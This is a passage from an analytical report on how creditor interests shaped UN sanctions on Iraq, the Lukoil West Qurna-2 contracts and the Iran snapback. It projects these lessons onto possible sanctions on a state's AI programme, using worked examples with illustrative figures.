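Iraq still had to pay 7 percent of the debt's face value, or about $53 million a year if it repaid the principal in 17 equal annual payments. With no interest and the first payment a year after signing, those payments were worth about $380 million in 2008 at the 12 percent discount rate used for Russia's other claims. With interest at an assumed 5 percent, Iraq would have paid about $80 million a year, and the payments would have been worth $570 million.

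The settlement was worth between $220 million and $330 million, discounted to May 2003, when the sanctions ended. The most pessimistic earlier estimate for the debt was $1.0 billion, which assumed that Iraq would have to repay everything left after the Soviet-era discount. The invasion made that assumption wrong because the United States wanted the government it had installed to start with much less debt.

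In 1994, Yeltsin told Clinton that Russia realistically hoped to recover $3 billion. Iraq eventually agreed to repay less than a third of that, starting about 15 years later.

### Was the write-off meant to win back the oil field?

Russia at first tied debt relief to oil contracts. In December 2003 Putin told an Iraqi delegation that Russia would write off up to two thirds of Iraq's $8 billion debt in return for a fair share of the contracts, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Russia sidesteps US in bid for Iraq contracts*. A Kremlin official said Moscow would do so "only if Russian interests are respected". The United States was then trying to keep countries that had opposed the war out of Iraq's reconstruction, so Russia had few other ways to get its companies in.

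The two-thirds discount Putin offered was almost the same as the 65 percent that Russia's agreement with the Paris Club required. He may have been asking for oil in exchange for debt relief that Iraq could expect anyway.

After the Paris Club deal, Iraq's interim prime minister, Ayad Allawi, called Russia's position "very noble" and said it would help Russia play a leading part in rebuilding Iraq's economy, RFE/RL reported in December 2004. But Allawi's government was temporary, with an election a few weeks away, and RFE/RL warned that the next government might give Russian companies no preference.

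That warning proved right. Talks on the debt failed in mid-2007 because Iraqi officials found Moscow's demand for preferential access to their oil unacceptable, according to The Financial Express' *Russia to agree remaining Iraqi debt write-off*. Russia wanted Iraq to revive Lukoil's contract. Iraqi officials told Reuters that Russia also wanted a part in Rumaila, another giant field, in return for the write-off.

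Accounts of the 2008 agreement differ on whether Russia got anything in return. News Sniffer's *Russia writes off its Iraqi debt*, a copy of a BBC report, describes an exchange in which Iraq would give access for up to $4 billion of Russian investment. Korsunskaya wrote that the agreement was expected to go through without conditions. Kudrin's statements support Korsunskaya's account. He claimed only that Iraq would pay "special attention" to earlier contracts and had promised to treat Russia with "maximum care", and he conceded that the legal details would depend on changes to Iraqi law.

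Investors were more hopeful, and Lukoil's shares rose 3.5 percent that day. Its vice-president, Leonid Fedun, said the company hoped to start work at West Qurna in three to five years (Zawya, 2008). But the following year, The Moscow Times' *Baghdad agrees to examine prewar contracts* noted that the write-off had not helped Lukoil recover its rights to the field.

Russia probably signed because holding out was no longer useful. It had already agreed to the reduction in 2004, and the shield kept Iraqi oil out of creditors' reach. Holding out also seems to have given creditors little power to block the last phase of Iraq's debt relief. Iraq had to seek similar terms from its other creditors before receiving it, but the Paris Club released that phase when only 58 of Iraq's 73 government creditors had signed comparable deals, accepting that Iraq had made its best efforts with the other 15. Iraq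 was also about to invite foreign companies to bid for its largest fields, and Russia had little reason to enter the bidding while in a dispute with the Iraqi government.

### How Lukoil returned to West Qurna-2

After the invasion, Lukoil argued that Saddam Hussein's government had cancelled its contract unlawfully in December 2002 and that the deal was still valid. In May 2003 Thamir Ghadhban, who ran the oil ministry under the occupation, said the ministry would stand by the cancellation. The Russian newspaper *Kommersant* estimated that the three Russian partners had lost $70 billion worth of oil, according to Probe International's *Iraq's Odious Debts* (2004). Iraq's oil minister had given the same figure in 1997 for Iraq's own income from the field, so the newspaper may have credited the companies with the government's share.

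Lukoil then looked for an American ally. In September 2004 the American oil company ConocoPhillips bought the Russian government's last 7.59 percent of Lukoil for just under $2 billion, and later raised its stake to 20 percent. Lukoil promised ConocoPhillips 17.5 percent of the West Qurna-2 project, out of its own 68.5 percent, if Iraq confirmed the old contract. A US company with a share in the field would have given the US government a reason to want the contract restored.

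Iraq never confirmed it. In June 2009 the two companies bid together for the neighbouring field, West Qurna-1, asking for a fee of more than $6 a barrel. They lost to ExxonMobil and Shell, which finally accepted $1.90.

China did better with its old claim. In 2008 its state oil company renegotiated its 1997 contract for the Al-Ahdab field, though Iraq changed it from a production sharing agreement to a service contract, which covers a company's costs and pays a fixed fee per barrel. The fee started at $6 and was to fall to $3. Al-Ahdab is much smaller than Lukoil's field, but the new terms suggest that Lukoil would not have kept its share of the oil even if Iraq had treated it as generously as China.

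In December 2009 Lukoil and the Norwegian company Statoil won West Qurna-2 at a public auction. They offered to develop the field for a fee of $1.15 a barrel and raise output to 1.8 million barrels a day. Rival groups that included BP, Total and Petronas asked for higher fees and promised lower output. Iraq judged the bids on fee and output alone, so neither the 1997 contract nor the debt agreement counted in Lukoil's favour.

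### What the service contract paid

The $1.15 is the most Lukoil's group could earn on each barrel, and much of it went back to Iraq. An Iraqi state company held a quarter of the project, as in 1997, and took a quarter of the fee. Iraq then taxed the foreign partners' share at 35 percent:

**$1.15 × 0.75 × 0.65 = $0.56 a barrel**

The contract also cut the fee to 80 percent of $1.15 once the companies' total receipts exceeded their total spending, and the fee could eventually fall to 30 percent. Missed production targets reduced it too.

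The next table compares the foreign partners' yearly profit under the two contracts. The 1997 figure comes from the earlier rough estimate of $17 billion over 23 years, with oil at $19.10 a barrel. The service contract figures are after tax and based on the full fee.

| Contract | Barrels a day | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 production share | 600,000 | $740 million |
| 2009 service fee | 600,000 | $123 million |
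| 2009 service fee, at the output first promised | 1,800,000 | $368 million |
| 2009 service fee, at roughly the output of 2025 | 460,000 | $94 million |

At the same output, the new contract paid about a sixth as much as the old one would have. Even tripling production would have brought the partners only half of what the 1997 terms offered. The gap grew with the price of oil because the new contract's fee was fixed. With oil at $70, the hypothetical production-sharing terms used earlier would give the company a profit of $7.56 a barrel, more than 13 times the 56 cents under the new contract.

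The service contract was safer, however. Iraq repaid the companies' costs from the field's output whatever the oil price, up to a yearly limit. If the price had stayed near the $10 a barrel of early 1999, the production share might have earned Lukoil very little. Lukoil had also expected a far bigger field than it got. In 2013 Iraq agreed to cut the target from 1.8 million to 1.2 million barrels a day, and output never reached half the new target.

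Statoil left in 2012, and Lukoil took over its share. Commercial production began in March 2014, almost 11 years after the sanctions ended. If the field produced an average of 400,000 barrels a day until November 2025, Lukoil earned at most about $950 million in fees after tax, or $760 million if the fee was 80 percent of the full rate throughout. These figures exclude the $150 million signing bonus that the partners paid Iraq and any profit Lukoil made by trading the crude it received as payment.

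The $950 million, spread evenly and discounted to May 2003 at 12 percent, was worth about $150 million. The lowest earlier estimate for the 1997 contract, a 25 percent chance of $1.7 billion, came to $425 million. Even $150 million overstates the value of the old claim, because Lukoil earned the $950 million under a new contract that any qualified company could have won.

### How Lukoil lost the field again

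On 22 October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Lukoil and Rosneft, Russia's two largest oil companies, over the war in Ukraine. Iraq then stopped all cash and crude payments to Lukoil, because banks and oil buyers that dealt with the company risked American penalties. In November Lukoil declared force majeure at West Qurna-2, giving legal notice that events beyond its control prevented it from carrying out the contract.

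Russia could not use its Security Council seat to protect Lukoil in 2025. The United States had imposed sanctions under its own laws, so there was no UN resolution or renewal for Russia to block. In the 1990s Russia could at least bargain over changes to the UN sanctions, but in 2025 the US sanctions alone were enough to push Lukoil out of a field that was already producing.

Iraq could not let such a large field stop producing, so in January 2026 the cabinet put the state-owned Basra Oil Company in charge of it. In February Iraq signed an initial deal with Chevron, one of the nine American companies that had told Iraq in the 1990s they were interested in its oil.

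The talks moved slowly at first. On 1 July the two sides signed a non-disclosure agreement so that Chevron could study data on the field. Iraq's new prime minister, Ali Al Zaidi, had just promised American firms priority ahead of a visit to Washington, according to *Iraq signs non-disclosure deal with Chevron to assess West Qurna 2 oilfield* (Mahmoud, 2026). In September Chevron agreed to give the Basra Oil Company technical advice during the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Chevron Signs Advisory Agreement with Basra Oil Company*).

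Al Zaidi's promise resembles Iraq's choice in 1997, when it also favoured a company whose government it needed. But Chevron also offered money, committing $200 million in October as an advance on a future signing bonus in return for exclusive negotiating rights (Van Heuvelen, 2026, *Chevron commits $200 million toward West Qurna 2 contract*). The advance was larger than the entire bonus Lukoil's group had paid. Watkins (2026), in *Why Iraq Fast-Tracked Chevron's West Qurna 2 Deal*, describes a one-year exclusive period lasting until February 2027, which suggests that the payment secured rights Iraq had first granted in February 2026.

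On 3 November the oil minister, Basim Mohammed Khudair, met Chevron's head of business development. The ministry then announced that they had agreed on the contract and expected to sign it before the end of 2026, according to *Chevron and Iraq Near Deal on West Qurna 2 Contract* (Lee, 2026). A week later Chevron was still in talks to become the field's operator and the cabinet had not yet approved the deal, according to MEED's *Iraqi cabinet expected to approve Chevron oil deal* (2026). By early December neither Chevron nor the ministry had announced that the contract was signed.

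## Financial claims on an AI programme under sanctions

As of early December 2026, the UN Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a state for developing artificial intelligence (AI), and no member is known to have proposed any. UN sanctions on North Korea do ban sales of electrical machinery, which would cover AI servers, but the Council adopted them because of the country's nuclear weapons and missiles. This section is therefore a projection from the Iraq case. An AI programme here means a state's data centres, the specialized chips inside them, and the organizations that use them to train and run AI models.

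The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speakers asked for shared reporting of AI incidents, ways to verify states' commitments and common tests for new models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also wanted governments to license the most advanced systems, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). In November the UN Secretary-General asked the Council for independent oversight of AI risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. None of the proposals in these accounts involved sanctions.

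A first sanctions resolution on AI looks distant. Before the Council can impose sanctions, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that thinking on when AI would meet this test is still underdeveloped. At the September meeting, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Even in a General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI passed by only 79 votes to 57. The United States and the European Union objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves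 AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

### Draft agreements that rely on sanctions

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have gone further than governments by drafting the full text of a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. The treaty, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban the largest training runs (the long computations that produce new models) and would move large groups of AI chips into monitored buildings. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would judge violations.

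Under Article XI of the draft, the Executive Council could call for sanctions on a member that broke the rules and take the case to the UN Security Council. Article XII, which also covers non-members, would have states try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before sabotage or military force, except in emergencies. The commentary cites the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent for force. Article XII of an earlier draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the same steps.

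The draft could repeat the problem that kept the sanctions on Iraq in place. Article XII sets conditions under which an attack must end, such as the target surrendering its chips, but sets none for sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Executive Council would govern by unanimous consensus. The United States or China could therefore block a call for sanctions and, presumably, its withdrawal. Each would then have a reverse veto on the Executive Council as well as on the UN Security Council.

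*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that writers on such agreements generally expect violations to lead to sanctions or referral to the Security Council. Some prefer to give members keys to one another's AI infrastructure that would let them shut it down. Other proposals include an international AI agency and an agreement on secure chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. These remain at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

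### Claims a permanent member could hold

The best documented present-day example is the US government's share of chip sales to China. In August 2025 the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return for export licences, according to *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025). In December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 chip for a 25 percent share, Caixin Global (2025) reported. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026).

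The money was slow to arrive. In February 2026 Nvidia had licences to sell small quantities of H200 chips to China but no revenue from them (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China*). In July a US official told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October and stopped shipping (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government's share for that quarter was about $600 million.

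Washington earns its share of Nvidia's chip sales only while it restricts the trade and grants exceptions. If it lifted its controls, Nvidia would have no reason to pay. The Iraqi oil allocations likewise depended on sanctions. A government with such an income would prefer licensed trade to either a complete ban or free trade.

American companies also own parts of AI projects in the Gulf. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its spending in the United Arab Emirates included a $1.5 billion stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The same month, AMD and Cisco announced a joint venture with Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to build up to 1 gigawatt of data centres by 2030. Neither Gulf state is under UN sanctions. If the Security Council banned payments as it did with Iraq, the companies could not take out their profits, and the US government would lose the tax on those profits.

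The nearest example for loans is a US executive order of July 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes its aim as spreading US AI technology around the world. The order lets federal agencies support exports with loans and guarantees. If a foreign government borrowed this way to build data centres and then came under sanctions, the United States would hold a claim much like Russia's claim on Iraq for Soviet weapons.

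A chip sale can depend on a government's permission. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, they were worth $15 billion. China's own import policy held up these chips, but UN sanctions could also block a shipment. A supplier that had delivered chips on credit before the sanctions would be left with an unpaid bill.

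No well-documented case exists of a government prepaying for computing in another state. The closest commercial example is a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, which G42 is to build and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. An operator that relied on this capacity would want any sanctions to include an exemption letting it keep using the computers.

| Claim on an AI programme | Nearest claim on Iraq | What the holder would want |
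|---|---|---|
| Loan or export credit | Credits for Soviet-built projects | Lifting, on terms that leave the target able to pay |
| Unpaid chip delivery | Soviet weapons sold on credit | The same |
| Equity in a data centre | Lukoil's share of West Qurna-2 | Early lifting |
| Share of chip revenue | Premiums on oil allocations | Controlled trade to continue |
| Prepaid computing or model access | None | An exemption that keeps access open |
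| Contract that starts when sanctions end | The 1997 Lukoil contract | Lifting while the government that signed is in power |

### A worked vote

Suppose a permanent member lends $10 billion to a state that has no veto, and the borrower spends it on data centres. The Council then bans the borrower from training new models and from paying foreign creditors. It allows an exception, similar to the oil-for-food programme, that lets the borrower buy supervised computing services for hospitals and schools. The borrower buys most of these services from the lender's companies.

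The table uses the same formula as for Russia's gains and losses, with the same 12 percent discount rate and the same 30 percent state share of its companies' profits. All yearly amounts start a year after sanctions end and last five years. All the other numbers are invented.

| Term | Assumption | Value to the lender's treasury |
|---|---|---|
| Debt recovered (D) | 70% chance of $2 billion a year | +$5.0 billion |
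| New contracts (p × V) | 70% chance that companies earn $1 billion a year | +$0.8 billion |
| Lost trade (T) | Companies lose $1 billion a year of profit from the supervised services | −$1.1 billion |
| Competition (O) | The borrower's data centres take business from the lender's, costing the state $500 million a year | −$1.8 billion |
| Quarrel with other members (W) | $400 million a year | −$1.4 billion |
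| **Net gain** | | **+$1.5 billion** |

The lender would vote to lift the sanctions if its vote could end them. This depends mostly on the size of the loan. If the loan were less than about $7 billion, with the same chance of repayment, the lender would do better to leave the sanctions in place.

But another permanent member could veto the lifting of sanctions, and the lender, like Russia, would bear the cost of the quarrel even if its campaign failed. With a 20 percent chance of success, the $2.9 billion from the other terms has an expected value of about $0.6 billion, far less than the $1.4 billion cost. The lender would need roughly an even chance of success to justify the campaign financially.

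A vote on stricter inspections could turn out differently, because the lender can block them on its own. Suppose the borrower threatens to give all the supervised contracts to another country if the lender accepts the inspections, as Iraq threatened Russia in 2001. Accepting would cost the lender's treasury $1.1 billion. If a veto caused a milder quarrel costing $200 million a year, or $0.7 billion in all, the lender would save $0.4 billion by doing what the borrower wanted. This calculation doesn't include the loan, so a borrower with little debt could have the same influence.

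### Chips lose value while oil keeps

West Qurna-2 held as much oil in 2003 as in 1997, but a data centre full of chips would have lost most of its value over those six years, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips become substantially more efficient every year. In the next table, we assume that old chips lose 30 percent of their value a year as a result, and we also discount both assets at 12 percent.

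| Years until sanctions end | Value today of $100 of oil profit | Value today of $100 of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $89 | $63 |
| 3 | $71 | $24 |
| 5 | $57 | $10 |

An owner of chips or of a data centre would bear this loss directly. A loan is nominally safer, because the borrower owes the same number of dollars however old its chips are. But if the borrower can repay only from its data centres, the lender's chance of being repaid falls as the chips lose value.

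In the worked case, suppose the amount the borrower can repay falls by 30 percent a year. After one year of sanctions, the lender's $1.5 billion gain from lifting them would be gone. After three years, lifting them would cost the lender about $1.8 billion, because it would lose the supervised trade and face new competition while recovering little of its loan. A government that at first wanted the sanctions lifted would by then prefer to keep them.

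The lender has the most at stake when the Council first votes on sanctions. The loan is worth at least $5.0 billion without sanctions and about $1.2 billion if they are to last three years, so the lender could protect $3.8 billion with one veto. A creditor whose claim depended on chips would have a stronger reason to block sanctions than the Soviet Union had in 1990, when it voted for the sanctions on Iraq. Because chips depreciate, the creditor would have more reason to vote against imposing sanctions but less reason to vote later for lifting them.

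New contracts keep more of their value. Finke cites about four months for the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned at the 1-gigawatt scale. Both are far shorter than the time needed to develop a large oil field. A borrower under sanctions could therefore offer a creditor profits soon after the sanctions ended, even if the old data centres were nearly worthless.

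Competitors might take those profits first. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said his company had conceded the Chinese market to Huawei and other local firms. A state cut off from foreign chips has a strong reason to develop its own. If it succeeded, foreign suppliers would gain less from the end of sanctions, and their governments would have less reason to vote for it.

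AI sanctions may also become harder to enforce over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. As computing power grows, a country that secretly cheats can catch up with the most advanced models sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

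Gan's model describes a voluntary agreement, so these figures do not predict how long UN sanctions would work. But the same growth in computing power could force the sponsors of sanctions to ask the Council for stricter inspections every year or two, and the creditor could veto each request. Russia used this leverage to soften resolutions on Iraq in 1997 and 1999, and a creditor in an AI case might have more opportunities to do so.

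### When access matters more than money

A permanent member might use another state's AI models to run public services, write software or do military research. That state could cut off access within hours, faster than Iraq could have cut Russia's orders. If the Council allowed an exemption, the member could keep using the models during the sanctions. It would then have reason to defend the exemption and to please the state that controlled the models, but little reason to seek an end to the sanctions.

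Suppose that in the worked vote the borrower threatens to withdraw its AI models, as well as its trade, if the lender accepts stricter inspections. Replacing the models would cost the lender $1 billion a year for two years, which would raise the cost of accepting from $1.1 billion to $2.8 billion. The lender would save money by using its veto unless the resulting quarrel cost more than about $770 million a year. Dependence on the borrower's models therefore gives the lender more reason to vote as the borrower wants.

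Other governments can make similar offers. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join their agreement by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. The United States could offer a creditor access to its models in exchange for a vote. This would last longer as an inducement than the release of Russian contracts in 2002, because the United States could renew access each year and end it if the creditor changed sides.

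The borrower's threat also depends on how good its models are. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, the next best. Any other state's models would be further behind, so a creditor could probably replace that state's models with American or Chinese ones if it could buy them. It could also avoid the threat if it already had a copy of the model and enough chips to run it. Access would influence the vote most if the United States or China were the target, but either could veto sanctions on itself.

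### A target with a veto

Iraq was not a permanent member of the Security Council. A permanent member could block UN sanctions on its AI programme by vetoing the first resolution. Financial claims on American or Chinese AI programmes would therefore have little effect on a Council vote on sanctions. They could still affect sanctions and export controls that states impose under their own laws, such as the US sanctions on Lukoil in 2025.

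In those cases the government with the financial interest may also control the restriction, and could then ease it without another state's vote. The US government's share of H200 sales, for example, gave it a reason to allow the trade, but evidently not a decisive one. Technopolis News reports that the United States issued new export rules on 16 November 2026, the day before Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping. China was also limiting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, so approving every sale would not have secured the US government's income.

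A more realistic target for UN sanctions is a state with large data centres, foreign lenders and no veto. Many of its creditors would probably be American or Chinese, because those two countries lead the industry. That would give financial claims more influence over sanctions than they had in Iraq's case. If the United States were the main creditor, it could refuse to impose sanctions, or keep them in place until it had agreed terms for repayment.

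### When compliance removes the source of repayment

Iraq could have given up its banned weapons and still repaid Russia, because the money would have come from oil. An AI programme may have no separate source of income, because the data centre that trains a prohibited model may also generate the income needed to repay the loan.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could require a state that broke the agreement to give up AI hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build the banned AI. In either case, a lender could lose the equipment it was counting on for repayment.

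In the worked case, if the borrower complied by surrendering most of its chips, the chance of repayment might fall from 70 to 20 percent. Ending the sanctions would then cost the lender about $0.7 billion, not counting the effects of any quarrel with other Council members. If the Council ended the sanctions and let the borrower keep its chips, the lender would gain $2.9 billion. The $3.6 billion difference is the lender's financial reason to push for weaker conditions. This incentive is stronger and more dangerous than the one Russia's claims created.

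A lender would have less reason to oppose the sanctions if they banned only the training of more powerful models. The MIRI draft would let people keep using current AI applications, so a monitored data centre could still earn money by running existing models. If that income covered the loan, the lender would lose little from compliance and could profit by persuading the borrower to accept inspections.

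Much would then depend on how the Council decided whether the borrower had complied. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing limits on AI, whatever the condition is meant to achieve. Others might spend money to keep the limits after AI became safe to develop. A creditor government on the Council would have similar incentives, and it could vote on whether to accept the evidence of compliance.

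## Rules that limit the effect of financial claims on sanctions votes

When the Security Council drafts the first sanctions resolution, it partly determines how much a creditor's vote will matter later. It can decide whether sanctions continue or lapse when members disagree, whether existing contracts may go ahead, and whether companies may sign new ones. The UN Charter also has rules on economic losses and abstention, but both are weak.

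### What happens when members disagree

The Council set no end date for the 1990 sanctions on Iraq, so the United States could use its veto to keep them in place, which is known as a reverse veto. When sanctions have an end date, a permanent member that wants them to stop can veto their renewal. In August 2023 Russia alone voted against renewing the sanctions on Mali, whose military government was a client of the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the sanctions lapsed. For Iran in 2015, the Council tried a snapback, which lifts sanctions but makes them easy to restore.

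| Design | If the Council cannot agree | Who can force that result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions with no end date | They stay | A permanent member that wants them kept |
| Sanctions with an end date | They lapse | A permanent member that wants them gone |
| Relief with a snapback | Sanctions return after a complaint | A permanent member that wants them back |

End dates on sanctions make a creditor's claims more influential. In the worked example of the AI vote, a campaign against open-ended sanctions was too unlikely to succeed to be worthwhile for the lender. If the same sanctions needed renewal, the lender could end them with one veto, for a net gain of $1.5 billion.

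On the other hand, an end date makes a creditor more likely to accept sanctions in the first place. Because the borrower's chips lose value, three years of sanctions would cost that lender about $3.8 billion of its loan, but one year would cost only about $1.9 billion.

Requiring the sanctions to be renewed each year would probably have changed Russia's conduct over Iraq more than any other rule. Yeltsin would not have needed to ask Clinton for help in 1994, because Russia could have ended the oil ban itself by vetoing its renewal. Russia might still have hesitated, since cheaper oil and a quarrel with Washington could have hurt it more than ending the ban helped. More likely, it would have asked for something at each renewal, such as payments on Iraq's debt to Russia. Russia could not bargain as hard over the oil-for-food renewals, because a veto would have hurt Iraq first.

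### How the Iran snapback works

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously in resolution 2231, which United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces. The earlier UN sanctions would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. They could return as follows:

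1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the draft failed, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

Russia could block almost any other Security Council decision on Iran with its veto, but vetoing a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted would only have helped to bring them back. To prevent their return, Russia needed nine votes for the resolution and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

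The Council used a similar method for some of Iran's nuclear imports. When a commission of the nuclear deal's members recommended a purchase, the purchase went ahead unless the Council voted within five working days to reject it. Under the earlier sanctions on Iraq, a single member could stop a contract by placing a hold on it. If the Council had applied the Iranian rule to Iraqi imports, the United States would have had few Russian contracts to release in return for votes in 2001 and 2002.

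The snapback was due to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered it seven weeks earlier, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. The votes below come from the UN's meeting summaries, Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) and the Associated Press.

| Date | Event | For, against, abstaining |
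|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | The three European governments notify the Council | No vote |
| 19 September 2025 | Draft to keep sanctions lifted fails | 4, 9, 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal's term by six months fails | 4, 9, 2 |
| 27 September 2025 | Sanctions return in the evening, New York time | No vote |
| 12 March 2026 | Council agrees to hold a briefing on the sanctions | 11, 2, 2 |
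| 17 September 2026 | Russia and China veto another year of expert monitoring | 11, 2, 2 |

On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, according to United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the Western members' vetoes made no difference. United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that the same four members backed the extension a week later, and that Russia's delegate then said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

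Iran argued that the Europeans had no right to trigger the snapback because they had broken "key commitments" of their own, according to the Secretary-General's report of December 2025 (United Nations (2025)). Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. The text supports Britain's position, since it does not require the complaining state to have complied itself. But many governments had refused to let the United States trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after it left the deal, so who could complain was already disputed.

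Russia and China now argue that everything expired on 18 October 2025. But paragraph 9 of the resolution rules out that expiry if the old sanctions had already returned, so their argument depends on the September snapback having been invalid.

### Compliance since the snapback

Russia and China do not consider themselves bound by the restored sanctions on Iran, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast*. The United States accuses Russia of breaking them. Ambassador Tammy Bruce said Russia had repeatedly acquired short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and had supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to a Voice of America editorial that presents the US government's view.

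The two countries have also kept the UN from supervising the sanctions. The committee in charge works by consensus, as the Iraq committee did. In April 2026 they opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the UN Secretariat's candidates for the expert panel. They also would not accept a chair for the committee. Council members treat the chairs of all their committees as a package, so this left every sanctions committee without one. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

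Russia and China failed to keep the briefing off the agenda in March because permanent members have no veto over procedure. They could stop the expert panel more easily because its mandate would expire on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had never managed to appoint any experts to the panel before their veto ended it.

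An American diplomat, Jennifer Locetta, said the UN experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia had also used its veto in 2024 to end expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. A group of states including the United States, Britain, France and Germany then set up its own monitoring team, which the Associated Press describes as one possible model for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate. By October 2026 Washington was seeking a new multilateral body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

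### A snapback for Iraq or for AI

With a snapback, the United States or Britain could have restored the oil ban by using its own veto. This could have answered one British objection to Kozyrev's 1994 plan, that nobody could trust Iraq once the ban was gone. However, if Washington wanted sanctions for as long as Saddam Hussein ruled, as critics charged, it would have refused a snapback too. Lukoil would also have been reluctant to spend billions of dollars on a field that the Council could close at 30 days' notice.

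A snapback would have raised the value of Iraq's debt to Russia and given Moscow a reason to keep Iraq disarmed. With no risk of sanctions returning, repayments of $800 million a year for ten years would have been worth $4.5 billion at the discount rate used earlier. A 20 percent chance each year that sanctions would return and end the payments would have reduced that value to $1.9 billion. If Russia had persuaded Iraq to cooperate enough to halve that risk, the debt would have been worth $2.9 billion. Under the actual sanctions, Iraq's cooperation was worth little to Russia because the United States could refuse relief anyway.

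The same incentive could work on a government that lends to an AI programme. But the snapback needs changes for this use:

- **Monitoring should last as long as the sanctions.** A separate end date let Russia and China veto the Iran panel. The Secretary-General could also appoint the experts, so that one Council member could not block them.
- **The waiting period may need to be shorter.** Thirty days is a large part of the time needed to train a new model, and inspectors would first have to detect the violation.
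- **The Council must settle who can complain.** A permanent member that earned money from licensed chip sales, as the United States has from sales to China, could profit by restoring the restrictions. Requiring a finding by independent inspectors would limit this, though a country with a veto might not agree to it.

The Council also stated in resolution 2231 that the deal's provisions set no precedent for other states. It could still copy them, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept a mechanism that they say Western governments abused.

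### Protecting existing contracts

In 1995 Russia agreed to complete a nuclear power reactor at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, under a contract worth about $800 million. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006. Resolution 1737 banned most nuclear sales to Iran but exempted equipment for light-water reactors and the low-enriched fuel for them. The resolution does not name Bushehr, but it was the only light-water reactor project under way in Iran. Russia voted for these sanctions and for three further rounds by 2010. It delivered the fuel in 2007 and 2008, and the reactor joined Iran's grid in 2011.

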